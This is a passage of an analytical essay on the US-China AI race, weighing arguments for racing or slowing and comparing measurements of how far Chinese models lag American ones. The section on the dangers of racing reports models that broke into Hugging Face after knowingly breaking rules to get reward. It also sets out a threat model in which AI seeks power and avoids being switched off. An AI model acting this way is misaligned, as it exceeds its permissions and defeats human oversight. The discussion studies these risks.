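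That estimate comes from multiplying the lead by the speed of progress. If a century of progress takes ten years, technology is advancing at ten times its usual speed, so a lead of two to three years equals the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years. A shorter lead would need faster progress to give the same advantage. The table shows how many years of ordinary progress each lead represents.

| Lead | 10 times usual speed | 30 times | 100 times |
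|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 7.5 years | 25 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 60 years | 200 years |

Aschenbrenner also considers it plausible that a lead of months would be enough for a decisive advantage. If AI improved itself quickly, those months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superior ones, which might shut down an older military by hacking it before any factory had built a new weapon. This argument assumes extremely fast self-improvement. A lead of years could be enough even with slower progress, but China would have to stay years behind. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is skeptical of a decisive advantage because China is behind "but not by years."

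The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, question the self-improvement itself. They expect diminishing returns, because each further gain in a model's performance has so far required multiplying the resources used, and they think chips, industrial capacity and electricity will become the bottlenecks. They wrote in May 2026, and by September Amodei was reporting that AI's work on its own successors had drastically increased the pace of progress. That settles whether AI can speed up AI research, but not how far the acceleration can go before hardware and power run short, and the difference between the table's columns depends on how far it can go.

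### Growth without a finish line

A second argument for being first does not depend on superintelligence or a moment of victory. In *AI Race*, a guest article for ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch distinguish definite races from indefinite ones and put AI in the indefinite category. A marathon is definite because it has a finish line and the result stands. The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War was indefinite because either country could always build more ships, so each had to avoid being weaker at any given time.

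Prasad and Welch expect the first country with economically transformative AI to grow faster than its rival, widening the gap between their economies. A larger economy matters in a long war. German and Japanese forces outmatched the Allies early in the Second World War, but the Allies had far more industry, and American carmakers helped build tanks and planes. Prasad and Welch want America to keep extending its lead unless fears about AI's existential dangers become overwhelming.

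Arbel and Tokson make a common objection, that the AI race has no finish line, whereas the Trump administration's comparison with the space race implies one like the Moon landing. They argue that a country could win a military AI race for good only by permanently disabling its rival, through conquest, destruction or a credible threat of annihilation, and that politicians who want that should say so openly. This objection is a serious problem for anyone who claims that whoever wins AI wins everything. Prasad and Welch can accept it, because they see an endless race as a reason never to fall behind.

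The arms-race argument requires a growth gap that lasts, because a brief one would leave the leader with too small a lead to look like dominance. Suppose two economies start at equal size, and one grows at 30 percent a year with advanced AI while the other grows at 4 percent without it. After one year the leader's economy is 25 percent larger. If the follower then acquires the same AI and grows at the same rate, the leader stays 25 percent ahead. If the follower takes ten years to acquire it, the leader's economy ends up more than nine times as large as the follower's.

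Arbel and Tokson expect a lead in AI to be relatively short-lived, because knowledge about AI leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and China's DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking equipment, where success depends on factories and skills that are hard to copy. AI runs on chips, so part of the American lead may also last. They conclude that superiority in AI is beneficial "on the margin", much like a lead in any other important industry, and that governments should weigh it against the drawbacks of pursuing it.

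*The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, supports Bauschard's point that a country can lead in one area of AI and trail in another. The essay calls the likely result asymmetric bipolarity, meaning two AI powers with different strengths. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races, including one to bring AI into the economy and another to bring it into national security organizations.

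This is a good objection to the argument that winning would bring economic growth, since an economy grows by using AI rather than by owning the best model. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence to solve robotics and automate factories as well.

### The nuclear deterrent

China would still have nuclear weapons however large the US lead, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome them. He argues that better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

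The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection published by RAND. Nuclear weapons allow a country to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. An enemy's advantage in tanks, money or even warheads does little to change that. To dominate a nuclear power, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed every weapon or a nearly perfect defense.

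A first strike would have to succeed against submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stockpiles at the same time, and nobody could rehearse it. Fearon counts thousands of uncertain steps. If a plan had 1,000 independent steps and no backups, and each step worked 99.9 percent of the time, the whole plan would work only 37 percent of the time.

The country under threat can also make the job harder. It can add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and choose its moves at random, so that no AI could predict them without further information. If missile defenses became perfect, it could smuggle bombs into the enemy's cities or send them by sea. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defense. One of Fearon's colleagues suggests that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the nuclear powers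 could keep their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

Fearon accepts that AI could be militarily important. It could help a country seize territory that matters less to its opponent, and China might use it to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also accepts that efforts to restore deterrence could be expensive and dangerous.

His argument is weakest on timing, because new submarines and hidden stockpiles take years to build, and in Aschenbrenner's scenario the leader would advance through decades of technology in those years. But the leader would also have to build its drones and interceptors and get them working together in an operation it could never test. It seems very unlikely to manage this with a lead of months, though success is harder to rule out with a lead of several years.

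Supporters of Aschenbrenner could answer that superintelligence might find methods nobody has thought of. Fearon compares this argument to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI could do anything that physics allows, he writes, racing to build it would make little sense, because no one could trust even their own government with it. Rendall and colleagues respond that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. They suggest that people wondering whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This possibility is a reason to be unsure of Fearon's conclusion but a poor basis for planning to win.

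### After finishing first

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks what the United States would do if it built AGI a year or two before China. Beijing would know that AGI was possible and would start a crash program, helped by whatever it could copy or steal. The United States could hack the Chinese projects, bomb them, license the technology to China, or enjoy a year of rapid growth until China caught up. Gwern doubts that a government would carry out any plan that kept the lead. Asking the AGI for a plan wouldn't help if the only plans that would work were ones the government was unwilling to carry out. The United States faced the same problem when it alone had the atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union soon built its own.

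Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win the race to superintelligence. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of the technology. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. He thinks China would agree because it would know it could not win.

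According to Rendall and colleagues, the plan works only if China does not attack while the US lead is growing, the United States can then either frighten Beijing into agreeing or disarm it and overthrow its government with tolerable losses, and Washington wants the safety rules. They say the Trump administration has shown little interest in such rules. The plan also relies heavily on political forecasts, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his 2024 essays, found his predictions more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

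The plan also depends on a long lead. Aschenbrenner argues that a two-year lead would give America time for safety and bargaining, while a two-month lead would leave no margin. A narrow win could therefore expose America to the dangers of a race without securing the settlement that was supposed to justify racing.

### A Chinese lead compared with an American one

Aschenbrenner warns that if China wins, a dictator with superintelligence could command robot police who never disobey and have AI check every citizen for signs of dissent, making the coups and uprisings that threatened past dictators impossible. He cites the Chinese government's record, including the detention of about a million Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong, mass surveillance and the threat to Taiwan. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, but he trusts democracies more because they can experiment and correct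 their mistakes. Anthropic makes a similar case in its essay on 2028, arguing that authoritarian regimes could shape the rules for AI and automate repression at scale.

Others think that superintelligence would threaten freedom whoever had it. Katzke and Futerman give this warning about American democracy, and Fearon cites research on how a head of state, a general or an AI executive might seize power with an AI workforce secretly loyal to one person. Presidents obey courts and elections partly because soldiers and officials can refuse to help defy them, and a robot army would weaken that protection in the United States as well as in China. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, accuses Anthropic of treating its beliefs about the contest as religious doctrine and being unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

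The value of an American win depends on what a lead would allow China to do. China doesn't need a lead to repress its own citizens. Models a year behind the best American ones can read messages and recognize faces, and an American victory would end the repression only if America used it to disarm or overthrow the Chinese government. A modest Chinese lead would give Beijing more say over technical standards and more customers abroad. It could also make an attack on Taiwan more likely to succeed, so Taiwan has more to fear from such a lead than the United States does. China would need a decisive strategic advantage to dictate to Americans, and getting one would require overcoming the American nuclear deterrent.

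An American lead is preferable in all these cases, because American leaders still face elections, independent courts and a free press. But the risk worth taking to get one varies widely between them. A Chinese lead that left America's deterrent and democracy intact would be a real loss, yet most Americans would surely consider it closer to an American win than to a disaster. In the earlier break-even example, that judgment is enough to make slowing the better choice. A Chinese government with total power over the world could be bad enough to make racing the better choice. But if a lead could bring that much power, an American monopoly would be dangerous too, and both governments would have strong reasons to go to war to stop the other from getting it first.

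### The dangers of racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant, for most of their argument, that AGI is coming soon and would give whoever controls it a decisive advantage, but they still think racing is against a country's own interests. They list five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. AI could take over, or the people who control obedient AI could use it to dominate everyone else. Fear of a rival's AI could start a preventive war. A series of disruptions could overwhelm society, or people could gradually hand over so much to AI that they lost control. Alignment removes only the danger of a takeover by misaligned systems. Reducing the other four dangers requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build.

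Racing would also leave less time for technical safety work. If it doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of models and use it in their work before a stronger one replaced it. Tests for dangerous behavior are of little use if competition keeps a company from stopping when a model fails them. Supporters of racing reply that safety research depends on having advanced models, both to study and to serve as research assistants. That is a good reason to build them, but not to rush to the next generation before anyone has learned much from the last.

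Rendall and colleagues group the dangers of racing under three headings: being overtaken, war, and loss of control. The first is that China might win. Since the United States could also be overtaken if it didn't race, this is an argument against racing only if an American sprint would push China into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of, as Rendall and colleagues believe it would.

War is the second danger. Racing would speed up the automation of armed forces and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A state falling behind might even let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries could each believe they would win. In Perry World House's collection, Miles Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a conflict before any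 human can step in, much as trading programs did in the 2010 stock market flash crash. In the same volume, Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could instead improve stability.

Prasad and Welch worry that if China briefly caught up in AI, Xi Jinping might see a "now or never" chance to attack Taiwan. But they describe the leaders of declining countries as most prone to this now-or-never pressure. One of their examples is Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 because it expected to become ever more dependent on the Americans. China might feel the same pressure if it saw the United States gaining a permanent lead. A larger American lead could deter an attack or hasten one, and their examples are better evidence that it would hasten one.

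The third danger is losing control of the AI, which Rendall and colleagues consider potentially the worst. Developers train models by rewarding behavior, but they don't know what goals the models acquire. Almost any goal is easier for a system to achieve if it has more power and nobody can switch it off. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had knowingly violated rules to get reward. The incident is good evidence that current training can fail, but not that a superintelligence would try to seize power. Rendall and colleagues cite a review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that it doesn't exist.

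The argument against racing depends most on whether advanced AI would threaten human survival, which is contested. Readers who expect alignment to be fairly easy, or who think people could contain a rogue system, will believe racing risks accidents and war but not human extinction. They may still oppose racing, but they will accept more risk to stay ahead of China.

Two popular arguments against racing, that winning would bring little and that AI could escape human control, are also in tension. If there are firm limits on what any AI could do to a nuclear-armed country, as Fearon maintains, they would also constrain a rogue AI, at least in a direct fight. A critic who uses those limits to question the value of winning has to account for them when describing the danger. (Fearon says he has no considered view on rogue AI.) Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mostly avoid this problem because they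 doubt the value of winning for a different reason. They suggest that a country with AI at level 30 might easily defeat one with AI at level 15, but not one that was only slightly behind. AI could then be powerful enough to escape its makers without making either country dominant.

### The careless rival

Supporters of racing reply that a careless rival poses the same dangers, since a superintelligence that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would threaten Americans too. Aschenbrenner warns that China could steal American models and then reach superintelligence first by taking fewer precautions. He wants America to have a lead long enough to spend, for instance, six months on safety at a critical point.

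The reply is correct that one country's caution doesn't protect it from another's recklessness. But a racing America would be less careful as well, so the relevant comparison is between a hurried America and a careless China. The odds in the break-even example can show how careless China would have to be. There, racing raises America's chance of finishing first from 60 to 80 percent, and raises the risk of disaster from 10 to 20 percent. Suppose those two risks apply only if America wins, and that a Chinese win carries a risk of *c* percent whatever America does. The total risk of disaster is then:

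- Racing: 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × *c* = 16 + 0.2*c*
- Slowing: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × *c* = 6 + 0.4*c*

Racing is safer only if *c* is above 50, which would make a Chinese project more than two and a half times as dangerous as a hurried American one. The odds are invented, but with any similar numbers China would have to be much less careful for racing to be safer. It isn't obvious that China would be less careful at all, since a ruling party determined to keep power has its own reasons to fear a machine it can't control.

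The calculation also holds only if the loser stops. If China built its own superintelligence a year later, with the same poor precautions, an American win would only have postponed the accident. To prevent it, America would have to stop the Chinese project, build defenses against its failure, or make it safer. The last option has a precedent. During the Cold War, as Rendall and colleagues recall, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. It could share methods for controlling AI for the same reason, without first winning a race.

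## How far behind China is, and how that is measured

How cautious the United States can be depends on how far China's models lag behind its own. Published estimates from 2026 range from almost nothing to nearly a year. Much of that spread arises because some researchers convert test scores into months, while others report the difference in scores as a percentage. The most careful estimates for late 2026 put China's best public models about six or seven months behind America's.

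### Turning test scores into months

The most widely used measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standardized tests, into one score. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together. A simple average would mislead because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have been tested on all of them. The index gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50 percent, and the slope is how steeply scores rise with capability. All these values are chosen to fit the known results as closely as possible. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch set it by assigning 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5.

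Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, measures the lag on a given day as the time since the best American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model does that day. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. Between 2023 and about January 2026, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed the original GPT-4, which was by then 14 months old.

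A lag measured this way grows each day until a better Chinese model comes out and then drops, so it is near its lowest just after a big Chinese release. At the end of 2025 the best Chinese score was 145.3, still below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3, which had come out in April. The lag had therefore passed eight months, up from about half that in July.

### Why eight points can mean four months or seven

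Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer or its partners. From January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight models trailed by an average of eight ECI points and four months. Those figures seem inconsistent, because the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points should take about seven months.

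Most of the discrepancy comes from the definition of catching up. ECI scores are uncertain, so the researchers randomly resample their benchmark results many times and recalculate every score each time, a technique called bootstrapping. They count an open model as level with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of these samples. An open model can therefore count as level with a closed model that is probably better. If the researchers instead require the open model to have a higher ECI score, the average lag rises from four months to six. The remaining month probably arises because the frontier moves in jumps. The researchers measure the lag from the last day before a jump, whereas a rate of 14 points a year implies steady progress.

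Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, illustrates the effect. It came out on April 20, 2026, with a score of 151.6, when the best closed model had 157.7. At 14 points a year, that 6.1-point gap equals a little over five months. Matching by date with the strict rule also gives five months, because closed models first passed 151.6 on November 18, 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. If, to allow for uncertainty, Kimi K2.6 counts as level with any model up to three points better, the lag falls to two and a half months, because the first closed models beyond that range appeared on February 5, 2026.

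The 5 percent rule picks out the most recent closed model that the open one might plausibly equal, so it gives a low estimate of the lag. It also favors models that few people have tested, because their wide margins of error make it easier for them to count as level. The six-month figure is a better guide to how much of a lead America could give up for safety.

### What the government testers found

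The US government measures the lag through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five areas, weighted each area equally, and fitted a simplified item response theory model in which tasks differ only in difficulty. DeepSeek V4 scored about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

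On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are higher by a factor of 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months. The choice of tests explains the difference, as some of CAISI's scores show:

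| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 78% | 44% |
| Cybersecurity (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

Both models score so close to full marks in mathematics that the test can barely measure any difference between them. The large differences are on tests that DeepSeek left out of its report.

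In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder suspected a political agenda behind CAISI's report, which showed the gap widening, and pointed to independent measurements in which it stayed roughly constant. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes it less likely that it picked them to show a widening gap. But its next result fits a constant gap better than a widening one. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, from June 2026, performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

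Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result for cybersecurity. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks. AISI also had models attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the open-weight lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

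This narrowing applies only to cybersecurity, and AISI warns against extending it to other skills. It also predates any open-weight model comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen. For open models in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier put the gap at four to eight months, using other organizations' data.

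### "Effectively closed": ratings and percentages

The best-known claim that China has caught up comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which says the performance gap between the United States and China has "effectively closed." Its evidence comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. In March 2026 the best American model, Opus 4.6, was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was rated 1,464. The report expresses this 39-point difference as 2.7 percent.

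In a rating system of this kind, the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other:

Win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

The 39-point lead means only that the American model should win about 56 of every 100 comparisons, excluding ties, which is a small advantage.

The 2.7 percent figure adds no information, because Arena ratings, like ECI scores, have no natural zero. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the two models would score 503 and 464. The American model would still win 56 percent of the time, but its lead would be 8.4 percent. If Arena added 1,000 instead, the lead would be 1.6 percent.

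Close Arena scores are also weak evidence of how models compare on hard problems. People who ask for a recipe or a short email may like both answers, even if one model is much better at research mathematics. American companies are close together on Arena too, with OpenAI's best model trailing Anthropic's by 22 points, more than half the US-China gap. Stanford HAI cites research by Singh and colleagues suggesting that a high rank may partly reflect adaptation to Arena, since companies can test model variants privately and training on Arena data improves results.

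Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, also reports the gap as a percentage. Its figure averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, then fell to 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the figure was about 3 percent by October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

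Percentages make more sense for test scores, which do start at zero, but the percentage gap shrinks as models approach full marks. If the leader scores 60 and the follower 50, the follower is 17 percent behind. If they later score 96 and 93, the gap is only 3 percent, yet the follower makes nearly twice as many mistakes as the leader. Converting a percentage gap into months also requires knowing how quickly the leader's score has been rising.

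### From Kimi K3 in July to the gap of November

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). On Arena's general text ranking, it placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40 percent less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted these results with estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, which had reassured American officials.

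Within days of the announcement, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated the lag in two ways in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The first used the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, on which Kimi K3 ranked third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing Kimi K3 with the American models just above and below it gave a lag of about a month and a half. The second used a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 and gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

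The two results differ because Kimi K3 was better at some tasks than others. Tests of agents and short coding problems made up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and coding was one of Kimi K3's strengths. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and scaling01 found that none of them covered cybersecurity, biology or handling very long documents. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35, even though Moonshot chose which benchmarks to include.

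A week after the announcement, the British and American governments tested one of the missing subjects. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks in which a model must exploit flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control of the target in about 20 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. In a 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading models, and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. It still did clearly better than GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, which averaged 11 steps.

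In November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Anthropic's new Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. That 28 percent gap compares with the 3 percent that Bloomberg Intelligence had reported a month earlier. The two organizations use different tests, and Artificial Analysis had changed its method since the summer, so the figures do not show that China fell back by 25 percentage points. Measured in months, the change was much smaller. Epoch AI put China's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind, and Ahmed reported a projection that the lag could grow to as much as nine months.

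A new American model widens the gap in points on the day it comes out but doesn't change the lag in months that day, because the best Chinese model still matches the same earlier American one. The lag grows only as time passes without a better Chinese release. This is how the gap in scores could grow from near zero to 18 points while the lag went from about five months to six or seven.

In July scaling01 suspected that American companies were holding back their strongest models, and predicted that China would no longer appear to be catching up once the companies released them. November's scores support that explanation. The same post extrapolated trends on the Artificial Analysis index and projected that Moonshot would overtake Anthropic in February 2027. That now looks very unlikely, which shows the risk of extrapolating from a model released a day earlier.

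### Looking backward and looking forward

All the lags above measure how long ago America had what China has now. The race argument depends on how long China will take to reach what America has now, and the two are equal only if both countries improve at the same speed. Suppose China is 14 points behind, America gained those 14 points in the last six months, and China gains 14 points a year. China is then six months behind by the measures above, but it will need 12 months to reach today's American level.

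There is some evidence of such a difference. scaling01 estimated an ECI score of 161 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. scaling01's extension of the trend for the best Chinese models reaches that score in March 2027, a forward-looking lag of 11 months, with a range of roughly nine to 14. Separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai, the company that makes the GLM models, gave slightly less than nine months. These are forecasts from few data points, but even the lowest central estimate is well above Kimi K3's backward-looking lag of about five months.

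Amodei's limit on pacing depends on the forward-looking lag, which is how long China will take to reach the present level of American companies. If those companies stopped now, they would stay ahead for that long. When America has been speeding up, the usual backward-looking figures understate this time, provided China keeps progressing at the same rate during an American slowdown.

### Private tests, unreleased models and open weights

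Even backward-looking estimates still differ by several months. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, attributes much of the difference to whether developers can see the test questions. The researchers set score levels on 17 benchmarks, usually five percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model to reach each level and the first open one. Open models lagged by four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the eight private ones. On both kinds, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since.

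The likely reason is that developers of open models train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. The researchers suspect that the lag on real work is longer still, because developers of closed models have more business customers to learn from. They also name two errors that could make the lag on private tests look too long. The first is that testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. The second is that OpenAI has had access to most of the FrontierMath problems. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running DeepSeek V4 on its own servers and still found an eight-month lag, so poor hosting probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

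The table sets the main backward-looking estimates side by side.

| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to about January 2026 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 by the strict rule) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 |
| AISI | Open and closed models, cybersecurity only, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
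| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public tests, 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, private tests, 2026 | 8 to 10 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the ECI, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Ahmed, citing Epoch AI | GLM 5.3, November 2026 | 6 to 7 |

Every row uses the date a company released or announced its model, which can be long after the company built it. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The public got Fable 5, a model of about the same strength, on June 9, three and a half months after employees had Mythos Preview. The lag between the models that American and Chinese companies have internally equals the public lag, plus the time American companies hold their models back, minus the time Chinese companies do. If the public lag were six months, and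 American companies held models back for three and a half months and Chinese companies for one month, the internal lag would be eight and a half months.

Outsiders don't know those delays well enough to correct for them. scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing by American companies could add about a month to the lag. Internal models matter most to anyone who fears self-improving AI, since a company can use a model to help develop its successor long before selling the model. Public releases matter more for the economy and for cyberattacks by outsiders.

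Several rows also use open-weight models as a stand-in for China. This works fairly well, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. When the LessWrong researchers repeated their analysis with Chinese open models alone, the results since July 2024 were nearly the same. Before then, China's lag was longer than that of open models overall, since the best open models often came from elsewhere. The substitution can also overstate China's lag. In March 2026, China's top model on Arena was ten points ahead of the best open-weight model, so the gap between open and closed models was larger than the gap between the countries.

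### Adoption, research and resources

People who say that China is winning often point to measures other than the best model. The Next Web (2026) cites several from the Stanford report. China files 69.7 percent of the world's AI patents, produces more AI publications than any other country (23.2 percent of the total), and installs nine times as many industrial robots as the United States. But the United States had 23 times as much private investment in AI, at $285.9 billion to China's $12.4 billion.

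Chinese models are also cheap enough to win customers without being the best. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test in which Bloomberg Businessweek and the evaluation company Vals AI had seven models build a website for a fictional coffee shop. Most of the websites worked perfectly. The job cost $48.99 with Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. One San Francisco start-up cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model, though its founder would use Anthropic if cost didn't matter. But American companies can compete on price too, and OpenAI's budget model built the same website for $4.35.

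China looks ahead by one measure of usage but far behind by revenue. According to China Daily, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, in the month before October 7, 2026, with about 85 trillion tokens. *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

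Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that Americans confuse comparisons of resources such as electricity and researchers with the lag in frontier models. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and power can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. China also trains many researchers, yet of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at American institutions in 2025. Qian concludes that neither advantage would matter much during a period of pacing.

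That conclusion is convincing for a slowdown of a year or so, because China could not turn its electricity or graduates into better models than America's in that time. It is less convincing as a reply to people who care mainly about economic growth, because growth depends more on using AI than on having the best model.

### The politicians' figures

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until 2026, estimated in 2025 that China was three to six months behind. 80,000 Hours quotes a longer estimate from him, that America was "only six to nine months ahead," which he took to mean that every month counted. The three-to-six-month estimate was at the optimistic end for China, even in a good year for Chinese models. The lag on the ECI never fell below four months, and by the end of 2025 it was more than eight. The six-to-nine-month estimate is close to most measurements from 2026.

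In September 2026 Trump said that the United States was ahead by "at least a year." All of that year's backward-looking estimates were shorter. A year is defensible only as a forward-looking lag, or as a guess that includes models American companies had not released. Chinese experts have claimed that the gap is much smaller. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that it had shrunk from two or three years to two or three months after DeepSeek's breakthrough.

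Trump's estimate that the US leads by at least a year fits badly with his opposition to a slowdown. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety work, and a lead of at least a year would cover the shorter end of that range even if China kept going at full speed. A lead of six or seven months would not, and Sacks's estimate of three months would leave very little extra time.

Few people in Washington have decided how large a lead is enough, so a precise estimate of the gap would not settle the matter. Several told Qian that the United States should first get further ahead so that it could be more comfortable with pacing. When Qian asked how far ahead, nobody had a clear answer.

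## What an American slowdown would do to China's progress

An American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers to the extent that they rely on drafting, though the race argument usually treats China's speed as fixed. In cycling, drafting means riding close behind another rider, where there is less wind and keeping pace takes far less effort. A December 2026 ChinaTalk article uses the term for everything China gains by following the United States, and concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think.

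### How much of China's speed is borrowed

Besides training on the outputs of American models (distillation), Chinese companies adopt efficiency improvements that American companies have already shown to work and pick up ideas from industry gossip. They can also save money by waiting to buy training material. Frontier companies pay high prices for new datasets and reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error, and vendors often sell the same material for much less a few months later.

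Just knowing that something is possible helps a follower decide where to put its effort. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although its makers had published little about how it worked.

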